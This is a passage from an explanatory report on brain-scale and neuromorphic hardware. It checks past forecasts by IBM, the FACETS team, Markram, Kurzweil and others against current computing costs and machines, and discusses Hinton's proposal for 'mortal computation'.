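At the prices of the time, a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, so matching a brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which means TEPS per dollar would double every 1.2 years. At that rate, the cost would drop below $100 an hour in about seven years for the low estimate of the brain's TEPS and 13 or 14 for the high one, or between 2022 and 2029. AI Impacts considered the result highly uncertain, particularly the growth rate.

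Computers have since reached that speed. The record rose from 23 trillion TEPS in 2014 to 204 trillion in June 2025, when Fujitsu (2025) announced a result from 152,064 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. Later that year, NVIDIA reported 410 trillion on 8,192 H100 GPUs, well inside the range for a human brain.

The price has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. At $2 an hour for each H100, near the low end of rental prices in 2025, the record system would cost about $16,000 an hour, or $0.04 per billion TEPS. That is 6.5 times cheaper than in 2015, whereas a tenfold fall every four years would have made it several hundred times cheaper. Matching a brain would now cost between $720 and $26,000 an hour. The low estimate was expected to reach $100 an hour by 2022 but is still above it, and the high one would have to fall more than 250-fold to reach it by 2029. If the price keeps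 halving every four years, as it has since 2015, the low estimate will reach $100 an hour in the late 2030s and the high one in the late 2050s.

The same calculation is more encouraging for a machine with a trillion connections, which needs 0.1 to 10 trillion events a second. For $100 an hour, one could rent 50 H100s with a combined score of 2.5 trillion TEPS, enough to use each connection 2.5 times a second.

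However, the benchmark is easier than running a brain. Modern search programs skip many edges that lead to points they have already reached, and those edges still count toward the score, but a spiking network has to process every event. Each H100 in the record run scored about 50 billion TEPS, while the older GPUs in Fudan's brain simulation each handled less than a billion synaptic events a second. At the Fudan rate, 50 GPUs would not reach even the low end of the specification.

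Small networks also give misleadingly high scores. On Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, a single computer drawing 83 watts scores 1.8 trillion TEPS, so ten of them would match the low estimate for a human brain. But its test network had only about a billion edges, a thousandth as many as a trillion-connection machine would have. Spreading the work over many computers can greatly reduce efficiency. One machine on the list scores 1.06 trillion TEPS with 167 watts. Another, with 128 nodes and a network twice the size, is five times as fast but draws 394 kilowatts, more than 2,000 times as much power.

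AI Impacts' companion estimate, based on arithmetic operations per second, has held up better. Grace (2015) combined several published figures for the brain's computing power with a price of about $10⁻¹³ an hour for each operation per second, and found costs from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. She too expected a tenfold fall about every four years. An H100 rented at $2 an hour does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the same computing power now costs a fiftieth of her 2015 price, although part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers. If the brain needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, matching it would have cost $1,000 an hour in 2015 and would cost $20 now. At 10¹⁸, the figure she cites for simulating the brain as a spiking network, the cost has fallen from $100,000 to $2,000 an hour, still 20 times the $100 she projected for 2027.

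## Past and present forecasts of a date

Engineers and futurists have been predicting the sizes and dates of brain-scale machines since at least the late 1990s, so many of their forecasts can now be checked. A forecast can fail because the hardware is smaller or slower than promised, or because it reaches the promised size but does not do what its builders said it would.

### A trillion synapses in a rack

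DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, which paid for the TrueNorth chip, began in 2008. HRL Laboratories was one of its contractors. Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008) quotes HRL's Narayan Srinivasa as saying that later phases would create a technology with about 100 million neurons and one trillion synapses, which is almost exactly the machine discussed here. He gave no date. HRL's best-known chip from the programme, which flew on a small drone in 2014, had 576 neurons.

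Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's part of the programme, avoided dates at the start. In *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, Modha (2008) wrote that the end goal "is inevitable, but is unpredictable". His team did have a target of a million neurons for a single chip. TrueNorth met it, with four times as many cores as the team had committed to, according to Modha (2014) in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*.

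The next target was a rack of 4,096 TrueNorth chips with 4 billion neurons and a trillion synapses, drawing about 4 kilowatts. At 70 milliwatts each, the chips would use 287 watts, leaving more than nine-tenths of the power for the rest of the rack. Three years later, Modha (2017) described a system with 64 million neurons and 16 billion synapses in one enclosure. Eight of these fit in a rack, according to DatacenterDynamics, which would give 128 billion synapses, about an eighth of the target. IBM doesn't appear to have built the trillion-synapse rack.

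According to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*, IBM and its partners had an even larger ultimate goal, a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would run on one kilowatt. That many synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which together would draw 27 kilowatts and take up far more space than a shoebox.

TrueNorth also can't change its connections as it runs, although the A and P in SyNAPSE stand for "adaptive" and "plastic". In 2014 Modha still listed learning among the features to add. The programme's first phase had produced tiny devices that adapt their strength, according to Research & Development World. IBM then concentrated on a design that existing factories could make, and TrueNorth uses ordinary memory. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) described the result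 fairly carefully, calling the synapses "programmable logic points" and noting that a brain has orders of magnitude more.

### Wafers for a billion neurons

The European project FACETS, coordinated by the Heidelberg physicist Karlheinz Meier, led to the BrainScaleS wafers. *Brain on a chip?* (March 2009) reported a working chip with 300 neurons and plans for a wafer with 200,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Nine days later, MIT Technology Review (2009) described the larger device as already built and reported a plan to connect several wafers into a "superchip" with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The article gives no date for the superchip.

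The team nearly achieved its plan for a single wafer. The Human Brain Project's *BrainScaleS system (NM-PM1)* lists 20 wafer systems in March 2016, each with about 200,000 neurons and 40 million synapses. Together they had 4 million neurons, 1/250 of the number in the superchip plan, and 800 million synapses, 1/12,500 of the number in that plan.

The superchip plan called for 10,000 synapses per neuron, but the wafer had only 250. A billion neurons would have taken 5,000 wafers, while 10 trillion synapses would have taken 200,000. Synapse circuits already covered most of the wafer, so the team would have needed much smaller circuits or a different way of storing synapse strengths.

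Researchers used only a small part of the system. According to the Electronic Visions Group (2020), the Heidelberg team that built it, the largest network run on it by 2020 used 1.4 million synapses and 76,000 neuron circuits, grouped in fours to make 19,000 neurons. The network ran on a single wafer and used about 3.5% of that wafer's synapses.

In another forecast that came with FACETS, *Brain on a chip?* suggested that practical neural computers could be five years away. Meier imagined a small add-on for home computers that might help with internet searches. No such product had appeared by 2014. Many phones and laptops now contain circuits for neural networks, but these are conventional digital processors.

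Even successful projects at this scale are slow. Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, says that the million-processor machine took 20 years to conceive and 15 to build.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference that his field could build a human brain within ten years. Fildes's BBC article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, reported this as a forecast of a "detailed, functional artificial human brain" that would be useful above all for research into mental illness.

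By 2019 nobody had come close to simulating a human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result in the ten years to 2019 was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, published in 2015. The promise still attracted money. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* notes that Markram had been saying "within a decade" for years when the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a grant in January 2013. The project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain.

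Within days of the talk, a critic on The NESS (2009), a sceptics' website, gave a different date, 2045. The critic pointed out that Blue Brain needed a supercomputer for one cortical column, a block of about 10,000 neurons, so a whole brain would need 10 million supercomputers. If computing power doubled every 18 months, reaching that much would take 36 years.

That estimate has held up fairly well for detailed neurons. The 2025 mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku had almost ten million, about a thousand times as many as Blue Brain's column 16 years earlier. Doubling every 18 months would have produced an increase of about 1,600 times. For simple neurons, 2045 was much too late, since IBM simulated 530 billion in 2012.

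Markram himself insisted on the difference between size and realism. When IBM's Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain in November 2009, Markram accused him of "mass deception", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He mainly objected that IBM's neurons were far too simple. IBM had reached that scale without claiming to reproduce what a cat does, whereas Markram had promised a working brain.

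### Dates based on computing power

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted when brain-level hardware would arrive by extending a price trend. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain's 100 trillion connections each perform 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ in total. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed around 2010 and a $4,000 computer by 2019.

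Kurzweil's supercomputer date was nearly right. In 2012, Sequoia had a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, matching Kurzweil's number. But IBM's brain-sized simulation on Sequoia ran far slower than real time, and Modha estimated that running it in real time would take 12 gigawatts.

His date for a cheap computer was badly wrong. In 2019, $6,100 (about $4,000 in 1999 dollars) bought about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second at the price of Nvidia's V100, a three-hundredth of what he predicted. Even at today's best price per operation, the shortfall is still roughly 50-fold.

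Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford University, were more cautious in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They gave separate dates for different levels of detail, because nobody knew how much detail mattered. Each date below is their estimate of the earliest year in which $1 million could buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Earliest year for $1 million |
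|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemistry of each neuron's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Every molecule, with random motion | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

In 2026, $1 million buys about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the price of a GB300 rack, a twentieth of the amount in the first row. A forecast of the "earliest" year isn't strictly wrong if the event happens later, but hardware has clearly improved more slowly than the forecasters assumed.

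The roadmap is more useful for a machine with a trillion connections. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if models of each neuron's electrical behaviour are enough, human emulations should be possible before 2050, and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. That puts a mouse-sized emulation between about 2030 and 2040. They meant an emulation that behaves like the animal, which also requires scanning a brain and working out what every part does, so the hardware alone could come sooner.

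Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil had left out most of what neurons do. Branches of a neuron can produce their own electrical spikes, so he compared one neuron to a small two-layer artificial network. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second, 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure, and concluded that machines were unlikely to surpass human intelligence explosively this century.

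Some of his inputs are doubtful. He says the adult brain has about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of the lowest estimate in current use. He also says that the cerebellum holds three-quarters of all neurons and that these average 25,000 synapses each, which implies more than 1,000 trillion synapses in that region alone. In fact, most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs.

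Accepting 10²¹ doesn't by itself push the date beyond 2100. Reaching it from today's 5 × 10¹⁶ for $1 million takes about 14 doublings, or 36 years if arithmetic per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years. His conclusion also requires hardware to improve much more slowly than that, which is plausible because many trends have already flattened. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹.

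Dettmers was more persuasive on how to judge brain simulations. He argued that brain-like activity is weak evidence of function, and that a simulated visual system that could recognise images would be much better evidence. Few of the large simulations described earlier would pass such a test.

### What the forecasters got wrong

| Forecast | Kind | Date promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE: a chip with a million neurons | size | end of programme | met in 2014 |
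| FACETS: a wafer with 50 million synapses | size | none | nearly met, with 40 million |
| HRL: a trillion synapses | size | none | not built |
| IBM: a trillion synapses in a rack | size | none | 16 billion in one enclosure in 2017 |
| IBM: 100 trillion synapses in a shoebox | size | none | not built |
| FACETS: 10 trillion synapses on joined wafers | size | none | 800 million in 2016 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $4,000 | computing power | 2019 | 300 times short in 2019 |
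| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10¹⁸ for $1 million | computing power | 2019 at the earliest | 20 times short in 2026 |
| Meier: practical neural computers | function | 2014 | missed |
| Markram: a functional human brain | function | 2019 | missed |

Six of the eight forecasts about size or computing power fell short, but four of those six had no deadline. The other two came true or nearly did, while both forecasts about function failed. Shortfalls in size or computing power were more common mostly because people made more forecasts about size. TrueNorth's inability to learn could count as a third failure of function, although DARPA's requirement for the chip specified a number of neurons.

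Both successful forecasts were for the next piece of hardware from a team that already had the money to build it. Most of the failed forecasts depended on someone later paying for hundreds or thousands of copies. A target announced without a budget or a customer is therefore weak evidence about when a trillion-connection machine will be built, even if the engineering is sound.

### What researchers expect now

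The 2025 review by Kudithipudi and colleagues, with 23 authors from universities, laboratories and companies, is the closest the field has to a common view. It defines "at scale" as the size, speed and energy efficiency needed for complex real-world tasks.

The review lists features that large systems will need and predicts that some will mature sooner than others, but it gives no years. The network should have layers for different levels of detail, few connections, little activity at any moment, and enough redundancy to tolerate noise. The hardware should send signals without waiting for a central clock, rearrange its connections while running, work with other kinds of processors and sensors, and track its own energy and memory use.

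The paper says that clear predictions are difficult, but one of its figure captions anticipates systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. That prediction looks set to fail. With under three months of 2026 left, the largest machine with a published neuron count appears to be Darwin Monkey, with just over 2 billion. The figure gives 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2, but lists it among recently announced systems. At Hala Point's ratio of 111 connections per neuron, a machine with 10 billion neurons would have 1.1 trillion connections, so the prediction is also the closest thing to a dated forecast of the trillion-connection target.

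In their review, Kudithipudi and colleagues seem more worried about software and uses than about size. Programmers still have to work close to the hardware, and a program for one chip often won't run on another. Quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars partly because a known algorithm would give it a large advantage at factoring numbers, but nobody has proved a comparable advantage for neuromorphic computing. They also cite a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026, which is about what IBS estimates it costs to design one 5-nanometre chip.

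The researchers Dickman interviewed at Los Alamos and its partner institutions are more confident. Jeff Shainline expects rapid growth if a commercial foundry runs the full process, but he doesn't say when that will happen. His group at NIST works on superconducting circuits that communicate with light, so the cortex-sized machine it plans would run 250,000 to a million times faster than a brain. The machine would draw 10 kilowatts.

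The published sketch of the machine, which is only conceptual, shows stacks of wafers about as wide as a vinyl record, each wafer holding a billion synapses. A trillion synapses would take a thousand wafers, and 100 trillion would take 100,000. To fit 100,000 wafers into a box two metres on each side, in 36 stacks side by side, each wafer could be only 0.7 millimetres thick, slightly less than an ordinary silicon wafer of that width. That leaves no room for cooling or optical fibres, so the design needs many more synapses per wafer. Shainline argues that making a million neurons is little harder than making one, but that doesn't address the problem of fitting more synapses on each wafer.

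### Strengths that can't be copied

Software normally outlives the machine it runs on, because any identical processor can run the same program. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, has proposed giving up this basic advantage. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he suggests analogue hardware in which every chip is slightly different and learns to use its own peculiarities. The learned connection strengths would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this "mortal computation".

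In exchange, the hardware could be much cheaper and use far less power. Factories wouldn't need to make every device alike, and analogue circuits could do the multiplication. Hinton thinks this may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. The standard training method doesn't suit such a chip because it needs an accurate model of every circuit a signal passes through. He therefore proposed a method that compares each layer's activity on real and false examples. It worked on a few small problems, using networks with far fewer than a trillion connections.

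A mortal machine could still learn from examples to give the same answers as another, a method known as distillation, but this is slow. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits. At that rate, it would take 80 billion sentences to convey as many bits as a trillion 8-bit strengths contain. Digital machines can copy that many strengths in seconds.

The main objection to mortal computation is that copying is worth more than the energy saved, and Hinton himself came to emphasise it in talks from 2023 onwards. Thousands of identical digital models can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned. A GPU rack uses about $350,000 of electricity in three years, which is the most an analogue replacement could save. Training a large model on 4,000 GPUs for 90 days costs about $17 million at $2 per GPU-hour, about 50 times as much. A company can spread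 that cost over any number of digital copies, but it would have to train or teach each mortal machine separately.

The objection is weaker for a robot or sensor that runs on a battery and has to learn about its own surroundings anyway. Analogue hardware also doesn't have to be completely mortal. HERMES can run networks trained in software because its designers controlled the variation between devices. But that control takes extra circuits and calibration, which reduces the saving Hinton hoped for.

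### Forecasts for this machine, and for AI

No forecast made in 2026 appears to give a date for a neuromorphic machine with a trillion adjustable connections. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where many people submit probabilities and are scored on them, have questions on human-level AI and brain emulation. Forecasts of these are poor substitutes because human-level AI may not need neuromorphic hardware, and emulation needs much more than hardware.

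The sources disagree about what brain-scale hardware would mean for AI. Kurzweil expected human-level intelligence about a decade after brain-level computing became cheap, because researchers could then develop the software. Sandberg and Bostrom treated computing power as one of several requirements for emulation, and Carlsmith likewise warns that having enough of it doesn't guarantee that anyone can create or train a human-level system. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a breakthrough like that of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew attention to deep learning in 2012, and note that it needed only two GPUs. They think the important advance could come on a small neuromorphic system, with large machines following. A trillion-connection machine would therefore be good evidence that networks of that size can run on little power, but only a weak reason to expect human-level AI sooner,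 especially as AI companies already run models with a trillion weights on ordinary hardware.
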